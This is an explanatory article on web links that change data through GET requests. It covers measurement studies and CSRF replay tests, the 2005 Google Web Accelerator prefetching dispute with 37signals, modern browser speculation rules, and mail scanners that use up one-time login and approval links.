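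Khodayari and Pellegrino instead looked for forms containing anti-CSRF tokens, assuming that developers protect forms that change something. Their crawler gathered 42,571 pages from 922 of the thousand most popular sites, and a script picked out every form with a token. This method can overcount, because a site that puts a token into every form would have its search box included. It can also undercount, since it would miss Maria's delete link, which isn't a form.

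| Collection | Sites | State-changing requests | Sent by GET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calzavara and colleagues, in the copy that Compagna and colleagues used | 51 | 924 | 121 (13.1%) |
| Compagna and colleagues, own collection | 23 | 67 | 5 (7.5%) |
| Khodayari and Pellegrino, forms with tokens | 922 | 6,951 | 721 (10.4%) |

The rows agree fairly well, but they amount to only two sizeable samples. The second row is based on five requests, and Khodayari and Pellegrino used the collection in the first row when they checked their result against earlier work. The GETs in the third row were concentrated on 88 sites, so the script found none on most of the sites in that crawl.

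Khodayari and Pellegrino replayed three of these GETs from each of the 88 sites to find out whether an attacker could use them. Seven of the 264 worked because the server didn't check the token properly. An attacker could have used them to delete a user's sketches on Pixiv or change a user's notification settings in Mailchimp. The other 257 may still be harmful to open. A token stops a forger on another site, but if developers put it in a link's address, a prefetcher working on Maria's own page will request the whole address, including the token.

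### POST requests that also work as GET

Khodayari and Pellegrino also tested sites that correctly use POST to change data. They picked one state-changing POST request from each of 602 sites, moved its values into the query string and sent it as a GET. They report that nine requests (1.5%) could be forged this way, on six sites. A sample with one request per site can't contain nine requests from six sites, so six sites in 602, or 1%, is the safer figure. The researchers confirmed the vulnerabilities by building a working attack for each of the six sites. The attacks could change a user's watchlist on IMDb, modify invoices on PayPal and edit a signature on iLovePDF.

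Golinelli and colleagues made the same switch on a much larger scale in 2026. Their software visited the 10,000 most popular sites without logging in, opened up to ten pages on each, filled in forms, pressed buttons and recorded the resulting POST requests. It then resent each request as a GET, first with the values in the query string and then with no values. They counted a request as interchangeable only if the first GET produced the same status code and nearly the same page structure as the original POST, and the empty GET did not. The empty GET excludes servers that return the same page regardless of the values.

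They found at least one interchangeable request on 407 sites, which is 4.1% of all the sites but 14.9% of the 2,734 where the software had a POST it could convert and replay. Of 14,244 requests, 1,228 (8.6%) were interchangeable. They checked 30 of the matches by hand and confirmed all of them.

Most of these requests probably changed nothing important, so the 8.6% doesn't measure the same thing as Khodayari and Pellegrino's 1.5%. The software skipped buttons and addresses whose wording suggested a destructive or state-changing action, to avoid damaging live sites. The largest group of interchangeable requests, 31%, appeared to be searches and filters, for which GET is appropriate. However, the software didn't reach pages behind a login, where most deletions and settings are.

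A smaller test, more directly relevant to state changes, covered 115 of the interchangeable requests, on 46 sites, that appeared to carry an anti-CSRF token. The researchers sent each request again as both a GET and a POST, with the token missing or altered. In seven cases, on two sites, the server rejected the POST but accepted the equivalent GET, so moving the values into the URL bypassed the check. In 78 cases the server accepted a bad token with either method, and it enforced the token on GET in only one case. The researchers did not verify whether any of the seven requests changed data.

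### From the share of actions to the share of links

All these researchers looked at requests that change something, or might, and asked how many use GET, but someone who runs a program that opens links needs to know how likely a GET request is to change something.

Suppose that tracker.example has 1,000 links and offers 50 actions, five of which run from links. Ten per cent of its actions use GET, but only 0.5% of its links change anything. If the developers then add 9,000 links to help pages, the first share is still 10%, while the second drops to 0.05%. The two shares are related as follows:

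share of GETs that change something = share of changes that use GET × (number of changes ÷ number of GETs)

The studies provide the first term on the right. The ratio in brackets depends on the site and on which of its pages the program reads, so a ratio from one setting can't be used in another.

The collection by Calzavara and colleagues gives a rough figure for one setting. The copy that Compagna and colleagues used holds 6,204 requests, of which 803 changed something by a method other than GET. At most 5,401 were therefore GETs, and 121 of those changed something, so the share of GETs that did is at least 2.2%. A program that opened links at random would very likely change something less often, because the researchers were signed in and looked for controls that change things. Their extension also ignored images and scripts, and it logged only one of any set of requests that differed only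 in their values. Many of the requests it did log came from scripts running in the page rather than from links.

Even people close to the research confuse the share of sites with the share of requests. SameSite Wiki's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* says that at least 10.3% of web applications change state on GET, citing Khodayari and Pellegrino among others. In Khodayari and Pellegrino's paper, 10.3% is the share of state-changing requests, and the share of sites is 9.5%.

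The replay tests are an even poorer guide to how often links change data. For the forged requests to IMDb and PayPal, the researchers composed the GET addresses themselves from the contents of POST requests. A crawler or prefetcher that only follows links would request such an address only if somebody, such as an attacker, had published it, but an AI agent that makes up its own addresses could arrive at one unaided. Plain delete links like Maria's are visible on the page, but Khodayari and Pellegrino counted only forms, and Golinelli and colleagues replayed only POST requests. Of these counts, only the hand-labelled collections could include such a link, and together they contain 126 state-changing GETs, more than a quarter of them logouts.

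## Google Web Accelerator and prefetching with a user's login

Google Web Accelerator opened links for people who were logged in, whereas the software Golinelli and colleagues used to replay requests on live sites stayed logged out and skipped controls that looked destructive. The accelerator tried to avoid dangerous links by guessing from the punctuation in their URLs. Google released it on 4 May 2005 as a free test version for Windows, meant to speed up browsing over broadband. Two days later 37signals, a small software company in Chicago, warned other developers that the program was deleting 37signals customers' data. In October, developers were still arguing about whether Google or 37signals was at fault.

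### How the accelerator fetched pages

One part of the accelerator ran on the user's computer, between the browser and the web. The other ran on Google's servers, which kept copies of pages and sent them on to users, according to Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*. Suppose that Maria had installed it in 2005 and opened her project list on tracker.example over plain, unencrypted HTTP:

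1. Her browser handed the request to the program on her computer, which passed it on through Google.
2. The list came back the same way, so the accelerator had the page's source, including the address behind every "Delete".
3. The accelerator picked addresses that she might open next and sent a GET for each, with her session cookie.
4. It stored the responses on her disk, ready for her click.

If one of the addresses in the third step was `/projects/7/delete`, the server deleted the project.

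Accounts differ on how the accelerator chose which links to prefetch. In *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), the post that started the dispute, 37signals president Jason Fried wrote that it prefetched the content behind each link on a page. But Consuming Experience's *Google Web Accelerator (GWA)* (2005), written after a few days of using the program, describes it as guessing, for example from the link under the mouse pointer. A commenter on Fried's post, "jpack," found that the browser reported each link the pointer passed over to the local program, which then often requested the page. If so, Maria could have lost a project by resting the pointer on "Delete" while she read the project's name.

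A login normally keeps crawlers out because they have no session. The accelerator started from pages that a logged-in user was viewing and had the user's cookies, so a prefetch would have looked to tracker.example like a request from Maria. Haacked's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) quotes Google's privacy policy, which disclosed that the company temporarily stored cookies from other sites to improve the program's performance.

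Developers had come to rely on logins to keep automated programs away from links that changed data, and some had learned to do so from an earlier accident. It involved Instiki, software for running a wiki, a site whose pages visitors can edit. Instiki was written by David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at 37signals who also created Ruby on Rails, the framework behind Backpack. In a comment on Heinemeier Hansson's post *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, a reader called Mark recalled that Instiki's "Revert" links, which restored an older version of a page, used GET. Search crawlers followed them on the public site instiki.org and kept undoing people's edits. A login would have stopped those crawlers, but it didn't stop Web Accelerator, which shared the user's session.

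Confirmation boxes didn't help either, because the accelerator took the address straight from the page's source, so the box never appeared. One reader of Fried's post had asked whether the accelerator answered "yes" to the box.

Google Web Accelerator left out HTTPS pages, which are encrypted between the browser and the server. Internet News' *Google Offers Jump in Search Speed* reports Google's explanation that it did this for security reasons. A program that sits between browser and server also can't read an encrypted page, or find its links, without interfering with the encryption. Several developers therefore recommended HTTPS as a quick fix, but it worked only because the accelerator sat between the two. A prefetcher built into the browser sees the page after decryption, so HTTPS doesn't protect delete links from it.

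### The missing Backpack pages

37signals launched Backpack, an online organiser for notes and lists, in the same week that Google released Web Accelerator. On 5 May a few customers reported that their Backpack pages were "disappearing". Fried writes that the company was stumped until it looked further and found the accelerator's prefetching. He told Hicks that 37signals put a block in place within 30 minutes of working out the cause.

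The block used a line that the accelerator added to its prefetch requests. Mozilla's browsers already sent the same line when they prefetched a page. For Maria's delete link, such a request would have looked like this:

```
GET /projects/7/delete HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example
Cookie: session=k3Qz81
X-moz: prefetch
```

Fried advised other developers to check for the last line and return a 403 "Forbidden" response before running any other code. Readers posted versions for several web servers and programming languages. One PHP version converted the header's value to upper case but compared it with lower-case "prefetch", so it would never have blocked anything. Another reader worried that a customer who later clicked the link would get the stored 403 response. Liip's *prevent prefetching from googles web accelerator* found that the accelerator requested the page again after a real click, as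 Google intended.

On 7 May a commenter named Brian objected that all of this was "purely reactive". The block worked only if a program announced itself, and he pointed out that wget, a common download tool, can carry cookies and follow every link on a site without doing so. He thought Backpack was still broken, but 37signals had switched it to POST the day before, as Heinemeier Hansson noted in *Google: Recall, Developers: Improve*.

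### Did the accelerator delete the data?

Fried's post contains no log entries and no example of an affected link, although a reader asked for an example. Later reports often relied on the post. Gruber (2005), for instance, quotes Fried's description and adds no test of his own. Several readers ran tests, but their results conflict.

| Who commented on Fried's post | What they did | What they reported |
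|---|---|---|
| A PHP developer | Watched a site's access log while browsing | Prefetches only of pages that the site had marked for prefetching |
| "matthew" | Opened admin pages with GET delete links, later including a test copy of the database tool phpMyAdmin | No deletions |
| "pb" | Built a page with links and GET forms, then checked the log | No prefetches |
| J. Macey | Turned on the option that highlights prefetched links | A prefetch after about half a second with the pointer on a link |
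| "jpack" | Watched what the browser sent to the local program | Many prefetches of links under the pointer, some with query strings |
| Sean | Watched the public pages of a company site | Prefetches of ordinary links |

Google's instructions to webmasters, quoted in padawan.info's *GWA is the new net SUV*, added to the confusion by explaining how to mark pages for the accelerator to prefetch. Some readers concluded that it prefetched nothing else. Others quoted an FAQ to show that ordinary links were not prefetched, but the FAQ was about Mozilla's browser. "pb" insisted for days that the accelerator prefetched only marked pages, then conceded that he stood "mostly corrected", though he still doubted that it fetched every link.

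The negative tests are weaker evidence than the positive ones, because a tester who opened a page and watched the log without leaving the pointer on a link might have seen nothing even if the program worked as Macey described. Google's own statements also indicate that the accelerator fetched links that site owners had not marked. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator ignored links whose address contained a question mark, because such links often carried personal details or performed actions like deletions. The program would hardly have needed that rule if it fetched only marked links.

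The question-mark rule may also explain why phpMyAdmin survived, as "matthew" suggested, since its commands ran from addresses with query strings. Many newer sites hid the query string by writing `/delete/2` instead of `?action=delete&id=2`, and Rails normally produced addresses in the first form. If Backpack's delete links followed the Rails pattern, the accelerator's filter would have let them through. Mayer at first called most reports of damage unsubstantiated, but after Hicks told her about 37signals, she conceded that the assumption about question marks might be wrong. Her account conflicts with the observation by "jpack" that the program also fetched addresses with query strings, and nobody in the thread resolved the difference.

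A reader called Stepan suggested a different cause, that a Backpack customer might have received someone else's page and deleted that person's data by clicking "Delete" on it. The accelerator was also showing people pages that Google had stored for other users. Visitors to the forum Something Awful saw pages with strangers' names at the top, and Google confirmed to Hicks that it knew of as many as five affected sites.

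Mayer's description of the fault counts against the caching explanation. She said that a person who saw the wrong page was not logged in as its owner and lacked the session cookies to act as that owner. Backpack would then have refused the click if it checked who owned a page before deleting it. Consuming Experience relayed reports that users had gained other people's rights, including the right to delete, so caching can't be ruled out for every site. For Backpack, the caching explanation requires more coincidences than prefetching does: a stranger had to receive someone else's page and click through a confirmation box on it, and the server had to accept the wrong session.

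Jacob Bøtter wrote under Fried's post that the accelerator had deleted sales leads from his company's database that morning. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, told Hicks that Apple's webmail logged him out after every click, and he blamed a prefetch of the sign-out link. That is plausible, but Consuming Experience found that the accelerator broke logins on many sites, and a fault in handling cookies would have produced the same symptom. Tao of Mac's *Google/Web Accelerator*, a set of notes based on inspecting the program's headers, reports `X-moz: prefetch` only on requests for pages that a site owner had marked for prefetching. If that was always so, the 37signals block, which relied on this header, would have missed the prefetches that did the damage. The notes acknowledge that the inspection may have missed something, and others built their blocks on the same header.

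The reports make it very likely that the accelerator prefetched some ordinary links with the user's login, and likely that this is how the Backpack pages disappeared. They don't support the claim that it followed every link on every page. The known damage at 37signals was small. Fried and Hicks both mention "a few" customers, but Fried mentions only Backpack pages, while Hicks describes deleted accounts on both Backpack and Basecamp, the company's older product.

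### The case against the sites

Ryan Tomayko, one of the first programmers to answer Fried, wrote that a site that followed web standards had nothing to worry about, because GET requests should be safe. He compared Backpack's delete links to pages built only for Internet Explorer, because both worked for the visitors their developers had in mind but excluded every other kind of program. Sivonen (2005) called such links "objectively wrong" on the WHATWG's mailing list and argued that Google was free to follow them without being responsible for the effects. Gregorio (2005), in *I'm sorry, I can't kiss it and make it better*, told 37signals that "your application was broken" before Google came along.

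This side's best argument was that an attacker could have triggered the same deletion without Google by putting a Backpack delete link on his own page, an attack known as cross-site request forgery. Simon Willison, a web developer who had first taken the other side, changed his mind because of this argument. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005), he had argued that hiding delete links behind a login was "a perfectly acceptable compromise". In an update, he accepted that a malicious page could use the visitor's session to make dangerous GET calls.

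The repair also took little work on a site under active development. Tom Moertel, a Rails user, wrote a function called `button_to` that took the same parameters as the Rails function for making links but produced a form with one button. By his count, it took ten lines of code. intertwingly's *Taking the unsafe GETs out of Rails* (2005) relayed the idea, along with a style sheet that made the button look like a link. Gregorio, like Sivonen, disliked making buttons look like links.

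### The case against the accelerator

Heinemeier Hansson's first defence was that the standard then said GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions, which allowed exceptions for good reasons. He wrote that many developers had treated a login as a good enough reason. Willison cited the official definition of "SHOULD NOT" in support.

This reading of the clause is weak, because few developers had weighed the consequences first. One developer in the thread, Richard, admitted that he had never thought to read the HTTP standard and had never seen the word "idempotent". Willison came to think that the clause still covered people who had thought hard before building a dangerous GET, but that anyone who had overlooked forgery and caching programs hadn't thought hard enough.

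Heinemeier Hansson also pointed out that browsers had always coped with pages that broke the rules, and that a browser that displayed only correct pages would have no users. In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking concluded that a program that breaks the existing web is itself broken, regardless of which side the specification supports. If a user installs an accelerator and loses her notes, the accelerator has harmed her, and she had no way to inspect Backpack's code beforehand. Many old applications also had nobody left to fix them.

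Google could not easily claim surprise, because its own services also changed data in response to GET requests. Readers of Fried's post found that Blogger, which Google owned, deleted comments through a plain link, and that Google's advertising service deleted campaigns the same way. One reader showed that a hidden frame on any page could switch a visitor's Google language to Pig Latin. The Blogger address contained a question mark, so Mayer's rule would have stopped the accelerator from prefetching it.

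Bicking also argued that earlier crawlers had collected pages without logging in, and sites had set up their barriers on that assumption, but the accelerator crawled pages while "pretending it's a user". His hardest example was webmail. Opening a message retrieves it, so GET is appropriate, but people also expect the message to change from unread to read. A reader replied that desktop mail programs download messages without marking them as read, so a web cache could too. A site can do this today by leaving the message unread when the server sends it and having a script on the page send a POST to mark it as read once it is on the screen.

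Part of the problem was that HTML had no plain link that sends a POST. Bicking (2005) proposed adding a `method="POST"` attribute to links, in the message that Sivonen was answering. The attribute never became part of HTML, and people are still proposing remedies. Unplanned Obsolescence (2026) describes "Button Actions", which would let each button have its own address and method, so that a "Delete" button inside an edit form could send a DELETE request.

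37signals was at fault for its dangerous links, as its critics said, but Google was also careless to ship a program that opened such links by the million without first testing it on sites like its own. Tomayko came close to saying that both were at fault when he suggested in the same thread that Google should recognise common misuses of GET, as browsers recognise badly written pages. Heinemeier Hansson wrote on 7 May that POST was the better way to change data and that the next version of Rails would make it easy to use, but he still wanted the accelerator withdrawn.

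### What Google changed

Google first dealt with the wrongly shared pages. It stopped storing pages from sites it knew were affected, and Mayer said it was switching off the mechanism that stored vulnerable pages, according to a news report reproduced in Delete Cookies' *Google speed bump draws scorn* (2005). She promised only that Google would redesign how it chose links to prefetch if its assumption about question marks proved wrong.

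On 11 May Google stopped offering the program for download, though people who had already installed it could keep using it. The Register's *Google puts the brake on Web Accelerator* (2005) quotes Google's notice, which gave the reason as "maximum capacity of users". Neowin's *Google puts brakes on Accelerator* reports that a Google representative denied any connection with the security complaints. Battelle Media's *Google Is Not Limitless* (2005) says many webmasters suspected spin. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

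The download returned in October 2005, and Heinemeier Hansson complained again. Tilkov (2005), in *GWA vs. RoR*, pointed readers to three replies to him, including Gregorio's, that explained why he was wrong. Andrews (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, warned WordPress developers that the new version didn't identify itself in its headers, so the 403 block no longer worked. Bicking (2005), in *Google at it again*, first wrote that Google had made matters worse, but then noted in the comments that the new version seemed to skip addresses with a question mark and was better in that respect.

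Prodoehl (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reproduces a passage circulating on the WordPress list that also described the program as excluding URLs with query strings and HTTPS pages. Bainbridge, in *Google Web Accelerator*, therefore told a worried colleague that a link such as `index.php?action=delete&id=123` was safe. The rule may not have been new, since Mayer had described it in May. Google may have repaired a filter that didn't work, or may have changed nothing that mattered to Backpack.

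The rule's weakness was predictable. Mozilla's browser already refused to prefetch URLs with query strings in 2002, and Willison objected at the time, in *Mozilla prefetching*, that this made no sense when sites could rewrite their addresses. A site that changed `?id=7&do=delete` to `/projects/7/delete` to tidy its URLs would have lost its protection, even though the link still did the same thing. The rule also blocks prefetching of many harmless pages, such as search results.

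In July 2008, three months before Google discontinued the program, webmasters were still exchanging ways to block it in a thread begun by Umbra (2008), *Google Web Accelerator*. One of them quoted Google's advice to refuse requests with the `X-moz: prefetch` header and reported that his own rule, which checked for it, seemed to work. If it did work, either the header had come back or Andrews had been wrong about it.

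### How sites and browsers prefetch now

Prefetching predates Google's program. Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalls that CacheFlow sold a prefetching cache in the late 1990s, and that the industry eventually judged such caches not worth the extra traffic. He thought prefetching made much more sense when the pages' publisher took part, as in a system he had helped build to deliver large documents to a financial company's staff.

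Present-day browsers largely work on that principle. Under speculation rules, the developers of tracker.example could put this in the page:

```
<script type="speculationrules">
{
  "prefetch": [{
    "where": { "and": [
      { "href_matches": "/*" },
      { "not": { "href_matches": "/logout" } },
      { "not": { "href_matches": "/projects/*/delete" } }
    ]},
    "eagerness": "moderate"
  }]
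}
</script>
```

This allows the browser to prefetch every address on the site except the logout address and the delete links. The "eagerness" setting controls when the browser prefetches. With "moderate", Chrome on a desktop computer prefetches after the pointer has rested on a link for about a fifth of a second, much as Macey saw the accelerator do. With "conservative", it waits until the user presses the mouse button or touches the link.

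Even with the cautious setting, the "Are you sure?" box appears too late to stop a prefetch. The script that opens the box waits for a click, which is complete only when the user releases the mouse button. If the developers had forgotten to exclude the delete links, the browser would send its GET when Maria pressed the button, before the box appeared and she could choose "Cancel".

MDN's warnings about logout and add-to-cart links therefore also apply on the cautious setting. Developers who allow every address except the dangerous ones have to list each exception, including any added later. They can instead list only pages known to be harmless, such as `/help/*`, but the browser will then load fewer pages early. Moving the actions to POST removes the need for either list, because the browser prefetches only with GET.

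Speculation rules also change who is responsible for an accident. In 2005, Google chose which links to prefetch, and 37signals learned of the problem from its customers. Now the site that wrote the dangerous link normally also wrote the rule that allows browsers to prefetch it. The restriction on prefetching from sites where the user has cookies prevents a page from making browsers load another site's delete link.

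The browser still labels a prefetch request, now with the standard header `Sec-Purpose: prefetch` instead of the improvised `X-moz`. If the browser is prerendering, which means it also builds the page and runs its scripts out of sight, the value is `prefetch;prerender`. Scripts in a page can't forge the header, because browsers reserve names that begin with "Sec-". A server can refuse the request with an error code, and the browser will then request the page again if the user follows the link, as the accelerator did.

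WordPress, the most widely used software for publishing websites, brought this mechanism to a very large number of sites at once. Since version 6.8, released in April 2025, it has added speculation rules to pages by default, with prefetching on the "conservative" setting. Many owners will never have chosen the feature or heard of it, so the exclusions have to work without them:

- WordPress adds no rules to pages that it shows to logged-in users, which keeps their sessions out of the matter altogether.
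- The rules exclude the login page, the administration area, and files such as uploads.
- They exclude addresses with a query string. This covers the usual add-to-cart link of WooCommerce, a popular shop extension, which has the form `?add-to-cart=25`.
- They exclude links marked `rel="nofollow"`, because some extensions put that mark on links that perform an action. Bicking had said in 2005 that he planned to mark his delete links in this way.
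- Developers can exclude any other link by giving it the class `no-prefetch`.

By default, WordPress also leaves the feature off on sites that use query strings for their ordinary pages, where a question mark wouldn't show whether a link was dangerous. On other sites, the old rule about question marks works better than it did for Google, because WordPress both applies the rule and determines the format of most of the site's addresses.

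If an extension lets visitors vote without logging in, through an unmarked link such as `/vote/12`, none of the exclusions applies and the browser will still prefetch the link, which casts the vote. On the "conservative" setting, this happens only after a visitor presses the mouse button on the link, so almost all of these early votes are ones the visitor was about to cast anyway.

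## One-time links opened by mail scanners

A mail scanner has none of Maria's cookies, so it can't delete her project through the link on her project list. A one-time login link needs no cookie, because the address contains the token. If a scanner opens the link before Maria does, the server logs the scanner in and then rejects the link when Maria opens it.

### Why the link works only once

Suppose that tracker.example lets people log in without a password. Maria types her email address into a form, and the site then works as follows:

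1. The server generates a long random token, say `Rw5kT9bQ2x`, and stores it with her account and an expiry time.
2. It emails her a link to `/login?token=Rw5kT9bQ2x`.
3. When a request for that address arrives, the server checks that the token exists, is still in date and is unused.
4. It marks the token as used and returns a session cookie, which logs in whichever browser sent the request.

Until the token expires, anyone who has it can log in as Maria, and an inbox doesn't protect it well. Okta's *Magic Links* (2020) points out that mail servers may pass a message on insecurely, that staff at the email provider may be able to see it, and that people share links and leave their inboxes open on unattended devices. The URL containing the token also stays in Maria's browser history and in the server's log. If the server cancels the token at its first use, these copies stop working once she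 has logged in.

Auth0, a company that runs logins for other companies' sites, cancels a login link after one successful use or when the user asks for a newer one. A reply in *Passwordless (magic link) setup issues* says that a lifetime of 15 to 20 minutes is often a reasonable compromise. These limits assume that the first request comes from the inbox's owner.

### When scanners open links

Microsoft recommends that organisations using Safe Links hold each message until its links have been scanned. In organisations that do this, the scanner always checks a link before the recipient can open it. But a scan may only compare the link with a list of known malicious addresses, which sends nothing to the site. According to Microsoft's step-by-step description of its mail filter, the filter opens a link in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at delivery if the link leads to a file or if an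 earlier check found the message or address suspicious. An email from a little-known site asking the reader to click a link to log in probably looks suspicious fairly often.

Safe Links also acts when the recipient clicks. It normally rewrites each address in a message to lead to a Microsoft server first. When Maria clicks, that server checks the original address against the list and redirects her browser to it. Microsoft also opens addresses without an established reputation in the background, so her browser and the sandbox may request the same one-time link within moments of each other, and only the first request succeeds.

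Ghost, a publishing platform whose readers log in by email, used to let a login link work for another ten seconds after its first use. That is long enough if a scanner opens the link as the reader clicks it, but security software was opening links at delivery, and readers were finding that their links had expired. Ghost later extended the period to ten minutes.

The simplest scanners send a GET request and examine the source of the returned page. A phishing page can evade them by building its fake login form with JavaScript, so some scanners load the page in a full browser and run its scripts. In *O365 URL Scan/Safe Links impact to one-time URL*, Yu (2019) asked on Microsoft's forum whether the company's scanning affected one-time links, and one reply was "Yes". Another user complained that the scanner rendered the page before the recipient did, triggering everything the page's scripts were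 meant to do.

### A failed login, step by step

The times in this table are invented, but the intervals resemble what one developer saw when he tested a login link with his work address. A request from a Microsoft IP address used the token about 20 seconds after he asked for the link, and the email reached his inbox about 30 seconds later.

| Time | What happens | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Maria enters her address, and tracker.example emails her a link | Unused |
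| 09:00:05 | Her company's mail system receives the message and holds it | Unused |
| 09:00:20 | The scanner sends `GET /login?token=Rw5kT9bQ2x`, and the server returns a session cookie to it | Used |
| 09:00:50 | The message appears in Maria's inbox | Used |
| 09:01:10 | Maria clicks, and her browser sends the same GET | Refused as "already used" |

Maria has clicked once, on a link that is 70 seconds old. If she asks for another link, the scanner will use that one up too. The developers of tracker.example probably can't reproduce the fault, because links work when they send them to an address without a scanner. They may also suspect that Maria clicked twice or opened an older email, since either would cause the same error.

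At 09:00:20 the scanner also got a session logged in as Maria. It presumably discards the session cookie when it closes the sandbox. If it also opened the links on the page behind the login, it could delete her projects, just as Google Web Accelerator could.

### Users who can't log in

The most common complaint is the one in the table. When Home Office Digital (2020) tested login links on a British government website, the user tests went well. After the launch, some people saw a message that their link had expired the first time they clicked it.

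In *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a thread on Auth0's forum, a developer blamed software from the security company Mimecast for the same fault at one of his customers. A second developer traced the failures to many requests from Microsoft IP addresses. Some of his users asked for several more links, and the login service then blocked their accounts. A third wrote that his corporate users, most of them on Outlook, could log in if they switched to their personal Gmail accounts.

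Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, ran into the problem when Outlook.com began using a crawler called BingPreview to open the links in emails. Drupal has two kinds of one-time login link. One begins with `/user/reset/`, ends with a random code, and opens a page with a login button. The other adds `/login` to the end of that address and logs the visitor in immediately. Drupal's own emails use the first kind, which a crawler can open without using up the link.

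The developer who reported the fault later found that his team had changed the button page to redirect straight to the `/login` address. Other site owners had been emailing colleagues the direct links that a command-line tool prints for administrators. As far as the participants could tell, Drupal's standard design had worked, and the failures came from sites that bypassed the button.

Drupal's contributors argued for years about what to do. Some wanted to refuse requests from BingPreview and similar programs, which works only while a site can recognise them. Others wanted to remove the direct links because they thought a GET request should not log anyone in. One developer tested his own module for more than six months on a site with over 4,000 users and reported that the links kept working. When a few people with Office 365 accounts later could not log in, he updated the module so that it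 could refuse requests from unwanted programs, and they could log in again.

### Actions nobody asked for

Unlike a lockout, an approval triggered by a scanner can go unnoticed. Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links??*, describes a company that emailed its staff links for approving or rejecting requests in its business software. In July 2023, requests began to be approved as soon as the emails arrived. The "Approve" link came before the "Reject" link, and when Kwitny swapped them, the system started rejecting everything instead. A log of IP addresses then showed that the HTTP requests came from Microsoft Defender, which includes Safe Links.

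Kwitny concluded that the scanner was clicking the first link. It may just as well have opened both, and the second had no effect because the first had already recorded a decision. In either case, whether the company approved a request depended on which link came first in the email.

Scanners may also have changed a mail filter's settings. SpamTitan sends its users a regular report on the messages it has held back, with links for managing them. The company warned customers that Microsoft's scanning had probably opened some of these links, and that it might have added senders to users' lists of trusted addresses or switched off the reports for some users. It thought a significant impact unlikely, but adding senders to the trusted lists could have let suspicious mail through.

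Approval links in an add-on for the task-management program Jira usually fail less seriously. The Plugin People's *Security Scanners consuming one time links* describes a scanner that opens the link when the user clicks on it and then sends the user's browser to the same address. The approval goes through as the user intended, but the user sees a misleading message that the token "has already been consumed". A scanner that opened the same link at delivery would approve the request before anyone had read it.

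Auth0 blocks an account after repeated wrong passwords and emails its owner a link to unblock it. In *Unblock account email link -> error page url already used*, customers complained that people who clicked this link for the first time got the error "This URL can be used only once", even though Auth0 had unblocked the account. An Auth0 employee confirmed that this happens because some mail systems visit the link first. In *Getting Authentication error "URL can be used only once"*, naresh.seth found that the link worked in Gmail but gave the error in Outlook.

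Auth0 sends the email so that the owner can decide whether to lift the block. If a scanner lifts it when the email is delivered, the owner can log in again despite the error, but someone trying to guess the owner's password may also be able to continue before the owner has read the warning.

Auth0 took a long time to change these links. Maksym, in *Safelink process with Microsoft outlook*, was still reporting the fault after Auth0 repaired its address-verification links in 2022. According to Auth0's *End-of-Life Rollout for the Uncustomizable Brute-force Protection Unblock Email Flow*, the company announced in June 2025 that it would retire the old design and began removing it from customers' live sites in April 2026. A GET request to the new link returns a form instead of lifting the block, and the form submits itself if the browser runs JavaScript.

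### Addresses verified without a person

Sites email new users a verification link to check that they can read mail at the address they registered. If opening the link is enough to verify the address, a mail scanner can do it. An attacker could register at tracker.example with Maria's work address and a password of his own. The site would email Maria, her company's scanner would open the link, and the attacker would have an account that the site treats as hers. He would not need to see the link, because he would already be logged in to the account he created. If tracker.example lets anyone with a verified address at Maria's company read the company's projects, he could read them too.

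Some sites go further and log in the browser that requested a link as soon as anyone opens the link on any device. On such a site, an attacker could enter Maria's email address, wait for her mail scanner to open the link, and be logged in to her existing account.

Trusona, a company that sells login software, warns of this kind of fraud and requires a second click before it accepts a registration. Its warning doesn't describe an actual attack. The reports of scanners verifying addresses by accident are few and thin:

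- In *Magic/tragic email links*, a discussion among programmers, a commenter called ctm92 wrote that new mail accounts "got confirmed automatically" because Microsoft Defender opened the links.
- In a thread begun by chris.bohn, in *Verification emails only work once; generates error on second use*, an Auth0 customer reported that a scanner was marking his users' addresses as verified. After more tests, a message apparently from the same customer said that scanners were probably not the cause, and that users were opening the link again after abandoning the registration halfway.

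Auth0 accepted that scanners were using up its verification links. Auth0's *Safelinks process* explains that a GET request to the link was enough to use up its token, which Auth0 calls a "ticket". Users who then clicked the link saw a message that Auth0 could not verify their email address. In July 2022 Auth0 made a self-submitting form the default for all customers. Employees had described the fault mainly as a nuisance for users, but the scanner's request had also marked the email address as confirmed before the user clicked the link.

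A false confirmation would do more damage when someone applies for a certificate, the file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site for a domain. The applicant has to show control of the domain. In one permitted method, described in *3.2.2.4.4 Constructed Email to Domain Contact*, the issuer emails a random value to an address such as admin@ or webmaster@ at the domain and waits for "a confirming response" that uses the value. When the issuer is Sectigo, someone must click an approval link in the email, according to DNSimple's *Troubleshooting Email Validation for SSL Certificates*.

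If opening such a link were enough for approval, a stranger could apply for a certificate for Maria's company, wait for the scanner to open the link and then use the certificate to impersonate the company's website. There appears to be no documented case of a scanner approving a certificate. Issuers can prevent it by requiring the recipient to click a button or type a value after opening the link. A ballot of the CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets the rules for certificates, proposed gradually ending all remaining validation by email and phone.

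### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Can Maria still log in? | Can a scanner still approve or verify something? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation page with a POST button | Yes | Only if it presses the button | One more click |
| Form that submits itself by script | Only if the scanner doesn't run scripts | Yes, if it runs scripts | Almost none for the user |
| Token valid for some minutes, not one use | Yes, if she opens the email in time | Yes | A stolen copy works too |
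| Typed code | Yes | No, if the email has no working link | Typing, and a limit on guesses |
| Link tied to the requesting browser | Yes, in that browser | No | Fails on another device |

**A confirmation page.** When a GET arrives, tracker.example can check the token without using it up, and return a form:

```
<form method="post" action="/login">
  <input type="hidden" name="token" value="Rw5kT9bQ2x">
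  <button>Log in to tracker.example</button>
</form>
```

The server accepts the token only when the POST arrives. Copes's *Build scanner-safe double opt-in* recommends the same division for confirming an email address, and notes that an automated program can still submit the form. Few scanners seem to press buttons, so the button stops most of them. However, every user has to click a second time, including the many whose mail isn't scanned. Frontegg, another login company, offers the extra step as an optional setting for its customers.

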